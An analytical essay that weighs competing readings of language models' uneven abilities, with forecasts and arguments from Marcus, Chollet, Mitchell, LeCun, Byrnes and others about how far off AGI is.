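In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This turns the critics' habit of looking for new failures into a measurement, in which the work needed to find the next test matters more than what happens to any one test. For puzzles and games, the trend fits the near-general reading fairly well. ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make ARC-AGI-3 and tested the games on about 500 people, but got less than six months of use out of the benchmark on the adapted setup. Outside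 puzzles and games, such tasks are still easy to find, since almost any household chore qualifies.

### Predictions about particular failures

Dated predictions are harder to adjust afterwards than explanations are, so they are a useful check on both camps.

In May 2022, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on five things that he said AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The last prediction already looks weak because both AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, but a few successes don't show that AI can convert any proof. At least for models that can't yet put a shirt in a washing machine, the prediction about cooking looks much safer.

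In 2022, image generators kept attaching details to the wrong object, and critics such as Marcus took this as a sign that the models didn't understand how the words in a sentence fit together. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander bet that larger models would solve the problem by June 2025. The test was five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander once claimed victory on weak evidence and had to take it back, but OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes well enough in spring 2025, before the deadline.

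Another optimist, Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI work, predicted in June 2023 that language models would largely stop inventing facts by 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored zero for avoiding invented facts on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. By November 2026, Mollick no longer counted invented facts among the main reasons that the best model fell behind people, so Suleyman's prediction seems to have been about a year too early.

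People who follow AI closely have also expected too little. Models passed Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the length of software tasks well before the end of the year. ARC Prize's expectation that humans would keep their lead in efficient exploration held for about five months.

Marcus's most recent prediction covers a whole class of tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, he calls the model a genuine advance. He sees its tendency to write down a game's rules in symbols as a vindication, because he has argued for such methods for years. But he doubts that the ability is robust, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best results where answers can be verified. Epoch AI's tests that autumn fit this prediction well, since even GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, didn't meet the standard for staff on any task.

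In this small record, predictions that models would keep failing at a particular puzzle did badly, while predictions that they would struggle with loosely defined work did better, partly because these are vaguer. Developers can't train for "open-ended tasks" the way they can for a benchmark, and it's also impossible to say exactly when models have stopped struggling with them. Marcus's version would be easier to check if it named the tasks, the score and the date. His 2022 list gave the date and, at least roughly, the tasks.

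## Weighing the two readings of the same profile

People who hold the near-general and different-competence readings accept most of the same scores but often emphasize different ones, so more scores of the same kind are unlikely to change many minds. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, notes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. Those who focus on the best results usually expect more from AI, though they need not, since a pessimist could argue that even AI's best abilities won't change much. Breaking each side's argument into steps makes the two easier to compare.

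### The argument from breadth

The best-known argument for the near-general reading starts from how many things language models can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, put it forward in 2023. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in Nature, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It runs roughly as follows:

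1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the same evidence should count for machines.
3. Language models do well at conversation, mathematics, science, writing and practical problems, often as well as experts.
4. So language models are generally intelligent.

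This conclusion is stronger than the near-general reading, which allows that some pieces are still missing. The argument could fail to prove that AGI has arrived and still support the near-general reading.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on models' ability to follow instructions. IBM's Deep Blue played chess only because its engineers built it to. A language model can attempt a task its developers never imagined, if someone can describe it. One of their examples is finding "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. Later computers were much faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose.

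Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson's article for the university. The first is adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. They claimed only that language models had reached the first two.

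The third step of the argument is the weakest. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in language and that have "quantifiable performance". Performance on much of the work at Epoch AI can't be quantified, and the best models of November 2026 still fell short on that work. A system could do well on every scored task and still be poor at a large part of what people do.

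The Turing test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people, so the test must measure how human a conversation seems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much cruder programs have reportedly passed the test by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

Their wider objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and Marcus's group also cite a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower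 their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

The news study is the better evidence because it identifies something models do differently, and testers can check whether newer models still do it. The group's economic evidence is out of date. It includes 2023 estimates of how much of people's work AI could do and a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Companies can also be slow to adopt a technology for reasons that have little to do with how general it is.

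### Nobody is good at everything

Chen and colleagues also argue that it is unfair to deny that a machine is generally intelligent just because its abilities have gaps. We count every ordinary person as generally intelligent, even though no person can do every cognitive task and most people can't do most expert tasks at all.

They use this to answer several complaints. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to get good plays as well as one who took one.

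The chess example also shows what is wrong with the argument. The two masters are equal at chess, but the fast learner would be the better choice to play an unfamiliar game next month. People's gaps are mostly things they haven't learned yet. Most adults can't run a payroll but could probably learn to in a few months. A model, by contrast, can do badly even with the relevant material in front of it, as happened with Epoch's charts, and every copy has the same gap.

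One reader discussing Chen and colleagues' comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* observed that a philosophy professor could say roughly which questions lay outside their expertise, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict. In the same discussion, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do but call it a human-centred bias to require control of a body, which is inconsistent because people can control their bodies.

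David Duffy defended the comment in the same discussion by comparing models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. These patients can't recall recent conversations and often fill the gaps with invented memories, but we don't usually say they have lost their general intelligence.

That seems right about the patients, but it doesn't help much in judging how far off AGI is. A person with severe amnesia can reason well and still be unable to hold most jobs. Someone can therefore have "general intelligence" in the everyday sense while missing a large part of the human range, but AGI requires the whole range. The fairness argument supports the view that models have something general, but it doesn't establish how much is missing.

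### Original results in mathematics

Models have now proved theorems that experts had tried and failed to prove for decades. Those proofs can't have been in the training data, and finding them should have taken ideas that go beyond what people have written. So models can reason about genuinely new problems, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

Aaronson accepts the main premise and credits OpenAI's October papers with "clever new ideas". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving a Clay Millennium Problem (one of seven, each with a million-dollar prize) would be a sign to start worrying. He is impatient with colleagues who, when AI passes the test they set, say they always expected it and name a new test that they promise will change their minds.

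Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had replied to a weaker form of the argument in February 2026, when models had solved only scattered open problems, many of them from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited the view of Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, that models produced such proofs mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some Erdős problems were open only because few people had tried them.

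That last point was reasonable in February but can't explain the autumn's results, because mathematicians hadn't overlooked the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP. Recombination is harder to rule out, because a proof can combine known methods in a way that nobody had managed before. But human mathematicians also work largely by combining known methods, so recombination would be weak evidence that models do something different in kind.

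A better reply is that the results may not extend beyond mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its model's design, its training or how often it failed. He wrote that the new system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever". The rough failure rate is now known, but the design and training details matter more because they would help show whether the method could work where no program checks the answers.

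Some people also credit the human partners. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. This fits the Riemann proof, which a professional mathematician guided for months, but it fits some other results less well. The same article mentions a 16-year-old student who solved several conjectures in combinatorics with her own AI system, run from a laptop. She had to build the system and choose what to give it, but she probably didn't supply the expertise of a professional mathematician.

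### Errors that people wouldn't make

The main argument for the different-competence reading begins with failures. Melanie Mitchell makes it in The Yale Review, and it has three steps:

1. A person who understands something difficult also understands the simpler things it is built from.
2. Language models do difficult things and then fail at simpler ones in ways that no person would.
3. So models don't do the difficult things by understanding them as people do.

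Mitchell's examples include models that answer a question perfectly in one wording but do poorly in another, and models that confidently summarise books that don't exist. In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. An adult who can do algebra would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

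The argument works only if the easy task is part of the hard one. Counting kiwis is part of doing word problems, so the mistake casts doubt on how the model solves other word problems. But proving theorems about prime numbers doesn't require knowing how to sit down, so a model that can't make a robot sit could still understand the mathematics. Many of the most striking contrasts between models' strengths and weaknesses are like the second case.

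Even when the tasks are related, the first step is a generalisation about people, who learn simple things first and build on them, and it may not hold for other minds. People also make errors that would look bizarre to an outsider. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. An alien that saw lengths correctly might wonder whether people understood length at all.

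An unusual error still shows that we can't use our experience of people to guess what else a model can do. The assumption behind Bhatia's test of random boards failed for this reason, since a model with a nearly perfect score still failed on the easiest board. But an unusual error doesn't show that the model's competence is narrow, because a very capable system with an unfamiliar design would also make unfamiliar mistakes.

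### Block's machine of stored conversations

The second step of the breadth argument assumes that good enough behaviour is evidence of intelligence no matter how a machine produces it. The philosopher Ned Block challenged this in 1981 with a thought experiment in which a judge talks to a machine by keyboard for an hour. Only so many characters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers have written down every sensible one in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

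This machine would pass any one-hour test. But it only looks up its answers, and all the intelligence in them came from the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. By a common estimate, each character of English adds about one bit of information, so the number of sensible texts roughly doubles with every character. It passes the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, at roughly 266 characters, which is only a few lines of conversation. Any machine that could exist must therefore work out most of its replies from something much smaller than the table, and finding rules that cover cases nobody stored is at least part of what we mean by intelligence.

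The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the same thought experiment against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, and he considers the size of the table irrelevant because the example shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. The example leaves open how large such a system must be, and Maudlin thinks language models show that it needn't be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

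Maudlin's other argument is better. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple is real, unless the shopper knows that many people have spent years making objects that look like apples. We know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers trained language models to produce text like ours, so asking for more evidence from the models isn't prejudice. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises a similar worry that the comment in Nature relies on functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is whatever behaves and functions like one.

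When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough to count as intelligence, Maudlin said performance alone could not. That may be a defensible view of what "intelligence" means, but it can't help predict what models will fail to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish between a critic who says a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI and one who says a certain method won't work. Only the second critic makes a forecast that a test could prove wrong.

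Block's machine is also a poor model of a jagged profile. A complete table would have no gaps. A partial table would fail wherever the programmers had left something out, a bit like a language model that fails at rare tasks. But a partial table couldn't have solved Bhatia's new puzzle boards or proved a new theorem, so language models must be doing something that a table can't.

### Approximate retrieval

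Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist whose group built the PlanBench puzzles, has argued that language models reconstruct something close to what they saw in training, which is more realistic than the idea that they look up exact answers. He calls this process approximate retrieval and says people often mistake its results for reasoning.

His argument depends on a test that renames the actions in a planning puzzle. If a model works out its plan from the puzzle's logic, the new names shouldn't matter. GPT-4 did far worse with them, so it was relying on its memory of similar puzzles. Mitchell gives similar evidence from programming, where GPT-4 did exceptionally well on problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

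One reply is that wording affects people as well. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. In a 1982 experiment, about three quarters of participants got it right when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but none did when a rule with the same logic was about letters and numbers. This suggests that much human reasoning leans on familiar material, but few would conclude that people only retrieve answers.

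Later models are a more serious problem for the argument because they do much better when actions are renamed. Kambhampati's own group described o1 as a new kind of model, a "large reasoning model". He has since questioned whether the steps such models write out are really reasoning. In 2025, his group trained small networks on maze problems and gave some of them written steps that belonged to different mazes. Those networks solved new mazes about as well as the ones trained on correct steps.

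That is a good reason not to treat a model's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer. But it concerns small networks and mazes, and it doesn't explain the answers. Approximate retrieval was a good description of much of what GPT-4 did, but it poorly describes a system that proves a theorem nobody had proved, unless "approximate" is defined so broadly that human reasoning would count too.

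### Byrnes on learning new concepts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of AI designed like a brain, offers a version of the different-competence reading that doesn't depend on odd errors:

1. People can form new concepts, get used to them, and build further concepts on top, for years on end. Over thousands of years, they invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to copy.
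2. Language models get most of their concepts from text in which people had already worked them out. Once training ends, their parameters stay fixed, and anything new has to fit into the context window or some notes.
3. So a model can have an enormous number of abilities and still lack the process that created them.

On this view, counting what models can do measures how much they have absorbed. Patel's complaint that models never learn a job is a small example of the same problem. An employee who learns which client hates phone calls has picked up a fact, but Byrnes's concern is larger. A mathematician who has worked with her own idea for five years can see things at a glance that she once had to work out, and Byrnes thinks no amount of note-taking can replace this.

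Defenders of the near-general reading can reply that his first step compares a single model with all of humanity. Individual people also learn nearly everything from others, and very few invent an important concept. Models also no longer learn only by imitation, since scored practice can lead them to methods that no person had written down.

The Riemann proof bears directly on the second step. In Lean, later results rest on earlier ones, and this proof runs to 17 million lines, far more than any context window can hold. Claude's part in it suggests that a written record can support much longer chains of new work than one might have expected. But Alpöge guided the project, and we don't know how often he decided what to build next. A developer could also train the next model on the results, which would put the new concepts into its parameters, but this would take months and be very expensive.

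The results of 2026 have weakened this argument less than any other for the different-competence reading. It predicted that models would struggle with work that builds on itself over long periods, and they still have few successes at it without a person in charge. The argument doesn't imply that AGI is far away. Byrnes thinks that researchers may discover how the brain learns, and that nobody should be very confident that AGI is more than thirty years off.

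### How four prominent critics have moved

The critics of language models aren't a single camp, and the results of 2026 have affected them differently.

Marcus has made the most public statements. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig by comparing them to Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues still described language models as "statistical approximation" without the flexibility, reliability or goals that AGI requires. By autumn, Marcus was more generous about GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's mathematics. But he sees the newest systems as using the symbolic methods he has long recommended, so he can praise them without changing his main belief. Their success is therefore no longer evidence against him, though it would have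 been if he had predicted that they would fail.

Chollet has changed his position more. In 2024 he claimed that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years because language models were drawing attention and money away from other approaches. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the claim in October 2026. But in September 2026 he was one of the reviewers of a post by his foundation, ARC Prize, that called Astra a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization". The foundation now also accepts that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so this is a much larger concession than accepting that a model got a high score.

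Mitchell's view has changed less. In June 2026, she accepted that AI could assist or even replace human intelligence in some areas, but argued that a machine trained mainly to predict text lacks the curiosity, the body and the concern about consequences that shape human learning. She also described models as a "cultural and social technology" like writing or the library, which gives people access to what others have learned. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presented her as holding that AI doesn't think or reason like humans. Both statements came before the October mathematics papers but needn't conflict with them, because a system can reason well without reasoning like a person. The library comparison is harder to reconcile with those papers, because a library can't prove new theorems.

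Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the firmest of the four. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe". Developers now also train models on images and on tasks where their answers are scored, so that claim no longer covers the systems in dispute. LeCun still regards language models as a dead end. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds systems meant to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

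### The view that unevenness will last

LeCun also rejects the assumption, shared by both readings, that general intelligence exists. He argued in December 2025 that people are highly specialised too. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and LeCun supported his own claim with a calculation.

Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. It can therefore perform only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible tasks.

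The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of those tasks are worthless. A typical one has no pattern, so the only way to describe it is to list the answer for every possible input. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it a weight so close to zero that failing at it would make no difference. People could be hopeless at almost every possible task and still be general across the tasks anyone would want done. LeCun accepted that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he mainly objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". In 2026, he and several colleagues proposed a different goal, a system that can quickly learn to beat people at any task that matters.

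His point about specialisation is still useful in a weaker form. Evolution shaped human abilities around survival, and training shapes a model's abilities around text and scored practice, so there is no strong reason to expect two such different processes to produce the same profile. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, made a related criticism of the comment in Nature by Chen and colleagues. They mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have assumed that general intelligence exists. Turing proved that one machine can carry out any computation that another can, but the universal machine is usually much slower, and speed may be part of being intelligent.

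In an October 2025 essay that lnebres quotes at length in *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy wrote that developers are "summoning ghosts", imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents, rather than building animals. An animal's brain comes from evolution, while a model comes from imitating what people put on the internet, so the two start at different points in the space of possible minds. He suggested that ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds, a line Hua uses as an epigraph in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*.

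The comparison with planes shows how this position differs from the other two. Engineers built planes that carry passengers across oceans without working out how to make them perch on a branch. If AI develops in the same way, it could do most valuable work while still failing at things any child can do, and "how far off is AGI?" would be the wrong question. But in an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that developers could make the ghosts more like animals over time, and that he thinks they should.

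Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI's abilities will probably stay extremely uneven. She gave the talk in October 2025 to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon. According to Durner, in *AI Jaggedness vs Transition Turbulence*, Toner expects progress to come in sudden thresholds rather than as a smooth advance of the whole frontier. The best scores of 2026 fit this forecast quite well. ARC-AGI-3 went from hopeless to nearly solved in six months, while no model managed to put a shirt into a washing machine.

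One objection is that AI may soon be able to fill its own gaps. If models become good enough at AI research, they could write the practice environments, discover the missing learning methods and remove one weakness after another, so the unevenness would last only until then. But AI research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, and that is one of the weaknesses that would have to be fixed first. Developers would presumably also still direct the effort at gaps that cost them money and leave others alone.

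The third view describes the present better than the other two, but it is a weaker theory because "unevenness will last" fits almost any future in which AI is not better than people at everything. It can be tested only if someone specifies which gaps will last and what AI will be able to do in the meantime.

### What would tell the positions apart

In the table, the near-general reading is the version in which the missing pieces are separate, the different-competence reading is Byrnes's, and the third column is based on the assumption that unevenness will persist after AI takes over most office work. Other versions of each position predict less.

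| Situation | Near-general reading | Different-competence reading | Lasting unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives an existing language model a lasting memory | Weaknesses in research, office work and everyday judgement shrink together | The model recalls more but still can't build new concepts on what it recalls | Work that depends on memory improves, and unrelated weaknesses hardly change |
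| Copies of a model work in a new field for years without new ideas from people | They keep building on their own results in most fields | They soon run out of new concepts in every field | They go far where they can check their results and stall elsewhere |
| Language models do most office work as well as people | By then, few cognitive tasks that people find easy still defeat them | This doesn't happen without a new way of learning | This happens while models still fail at many tasks that people find easy |
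| Researchers build a system that learns as a brain does | It has little advantage over a language model with the missing pieces added | It overtakes language models with far less training data | It is better at some tasks and worse at others, so people use both |

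## Turning an uneven profile into an estimate of distance

Nobody has yet let copies of a language model work alone in a new field for years, or given one a memory as dependable as a person's, so anyone estimating the distance now has to rely on the gaps researchers already know about.

### Why a count of gaps is not a distance

The simplest method is to count the domains where a model scores zero and see how fast the count falls. GPT-4 (2023) scored zero in four of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure AGI, and GPT-5 (2025) in only one. At that pace, the last zero would have disappeared by the summer of 2026.

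But the three domains where models got past zero were on-the-spot reasoning, vision and hearing, and progress in hearing is hardly evidence about how long it takes to build a lasting memory. GPT-5 scored only four of the ten points for vision, so a domain can drop off the list of zeros long before models close the gap in it.

Gaps also close at very different rates, and a low score doesn't reliably predict how fast a gap will close. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid test in November 2026, no model got any clothes into the washing machine. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil said he expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so this forecast doesn't reflect general optimism.

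In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits misjudging distances of this kind. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. The first four doublings took four months and added about seven points, while the next three took two months and added 55. In July, someone measuring the distance in points would have thought models had covered very little of it.

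The causes of a model's failures may matter most in estimating how far off general intelligence is. One invention could fix several failures if they all come from the lack of a lasting memory, whereas fewer failures with separate causes could take longer to fix.

### Updating between the two readings

A better use of the known failures is to ask how likely each result would be if the near-general reading were right, and how likely if the different-competence reading were right. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

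new odds = old odds × (probability on the near-general reading ÷ probability on the different-competence reading)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the two readings even odds, and that under either reading critics have a 90% chance of finding a simple task that a new model fails. Finding one multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay even. Most of the silly mistakes that people share online likewise don't help decide between the two readings.

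What happens to a failure afterwards is more informative. Leaving aside failures that only a special harness fixes, the probabilities might be:

| What happens to the failure within two years | Near-general reading | Different-competence reading | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes without targeted training | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for the near-general reading |
| It closes only after targeted training | 30% | 60% | 2 to 1 for the different-competence reading |
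| It stays open | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the different-competence reading |

Outsiders often know that a failure has disappeared but not how. With these numbers, the chance that it disappears by either route is 90% if the near-general reading is right and 80% if the different-competence reading is right, so seeing it disappear would move even odds only to 9 to 8. This is roughly our position with ARC-AGI-3, because we don't know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on thousands of invented games. We would learn more about which reading is right if OpenAI disclosed whether it did than if another model got a perfect score.

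Counting related results separately can easily lead to overconfidence. If ten unrelated failures disappeared without targeted training, and each tripled the odds, even odds would become 59,049 to 1. But if all ten were spelling mistakes caused by the way a tokeniser splits words, a single change could fix them all. Together they would then count roughly as one result, for odds of 3 to 1. The same discount applies to a critic's list of ten remaining failures if they share a cause.

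Forecasters also have to write down their probabilities before the result comes in, because people otherwise tend to raise the bar after each success, as Aaronson complains. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026.

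Even well-founded odds on which reading is right don't give a date for AGI. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years if the near-general reading is right and a 15% chance if the other is. Even odds between the readings then give an overall chance of 32.5%, and odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the near-general reading give about 41%. Tripling the odds adds less than nine points, so someone can be fairly sure which reading is right and still be very unsure about timing.

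### Projecting the average and the weakest ability

The estimated date also depends on how fast each ability improves and which ones have to reach the target. Imagine a system with three abilities that score 60, 60 and 40 and gain a constant 10, 10 and 5 points a year, where the target is 80. The average starts at 53.3 and rises by 8.3 points a year, so it reaches 80 in 3.2 years, when the three scores are 92, 92 and 56. The weakest ability takes eight years to reach 80. In practice, the last gaps might close more slowly because they are the hardest, or faster because AI helps with the research.

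If the two stronger abilities improved twice as fast, the average would reach 80 in 1.8 years, but the weakest ability would still take eight years to get there. Much of the most dramatic progress of 2026 was in mathematics, where models were already strong. That progress should therefore shorten an estimate based on the average much more than one based on the weakest ability, unless the stronger abilities help improve the weaker ones.

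Which of the two projections to use depends on what someone means by AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Shane Legg would test for Minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to pass all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Teams with full access to its details would then search for a weak point for months, and the system would pass only if they found none. A single serious weakness is enough to fail, so the date when a system passes depends on its weakest ability.

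OpenAI's definition, an AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, is closer to the average, because a system could meet it even if some of its abilities were well below human level. Two people could agree on every score and rate in the example and still give dates nearly five years apart.

### How one missing ability holds back a whole job

The weakest ability also matters to employers, however AGI is defined. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that even a very capable AI can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at one essential step. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI does nine of them instantly. The job now takes one hour instead of ten, but the employer still needs someone who can do the tenth step, and making the AI better at the other nine saves no more time.

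The saving is smaller if the weakness affects the other steps. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment for Epoch AI and mistook failed runs for a finding, its coding was easy to accept, but someone still had to go back through the work to find that the conclusion was wrong. A model that can't judge its own results can take up a lot of a person's time even when it does most steps well.

Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the single technical or social problem that holds back an entire system. Solving it can suddenly make a whole category of work possible. A job might go unautomated for years and then change quickly, even though the models' average score has hardly moved. Slow adoption is therefore a poor measure of how much progress remains.

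Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Even if a model designed perfect drugs, they would still need clinical trials and regulatory approval. In an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, one of the guests similarly says that more horsepower was only part of the Industrial Revolution, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities were all changing too. On this view, very smart AI is one of many changes that have to happen together. That is a good reason to expect full automation to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a system with human-level abilities.

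### What forecasters conclude from the evidence

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

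Patel reached this position without adopting the near-general reading. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still describes current models as worse than people at almost everything and calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. Patel's view of which abilities are enough has changed. Models made hundreds of discoveries in mathematics by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this approach. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which methods make training work better.

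Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's figure covers the kind of task at which models were already strongest, so it is weaker evidence about deciding which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic's figure measures how the company divides up its work, not how fast the work goes.

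Erdil is less convinced. The main disagreement is over the chance of a software-only singularity, in which better AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and data more efficiently, and the resulting AI then finds still better ways. If this loop continued for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives that a 10 to 20% chance within three years, because he doesn't think the evidence so far is enough to be confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, puts it at over 50%. He expects weaknesses such as the models' need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does all the research.

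Legg has become more optimistic about Minimal AGI. In September 2026, he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). In November, Digg reported a provisional estimate of 65% for its arrival before 2028. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast in autumn 2026 |
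|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
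| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |

### Disagreements about definitions and about evidence

The widest disagreement is over whether AGI has already arrived, and much of it is about what the term means. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

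Legg rejected both statements and also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition. 凤凰网 reports that he found some of what the models do impressive but did not think they could yet do most economically valuable cognitive work. Unlike the question of whether AGI is a spiritual concept, that doubt could be settled by testing the models on real jobs.

Different definitions of AGI can also hide a disagreement. Legg and Hassabis give similar dates, but Legg's is for Minimal AGI and Hassabis's is for the full human range. In an interview described by The Decoder, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI. If Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow in the early 2030s, at least a year later than Hassabis expects. They seem to disagree about how long the hardest abilities will take.

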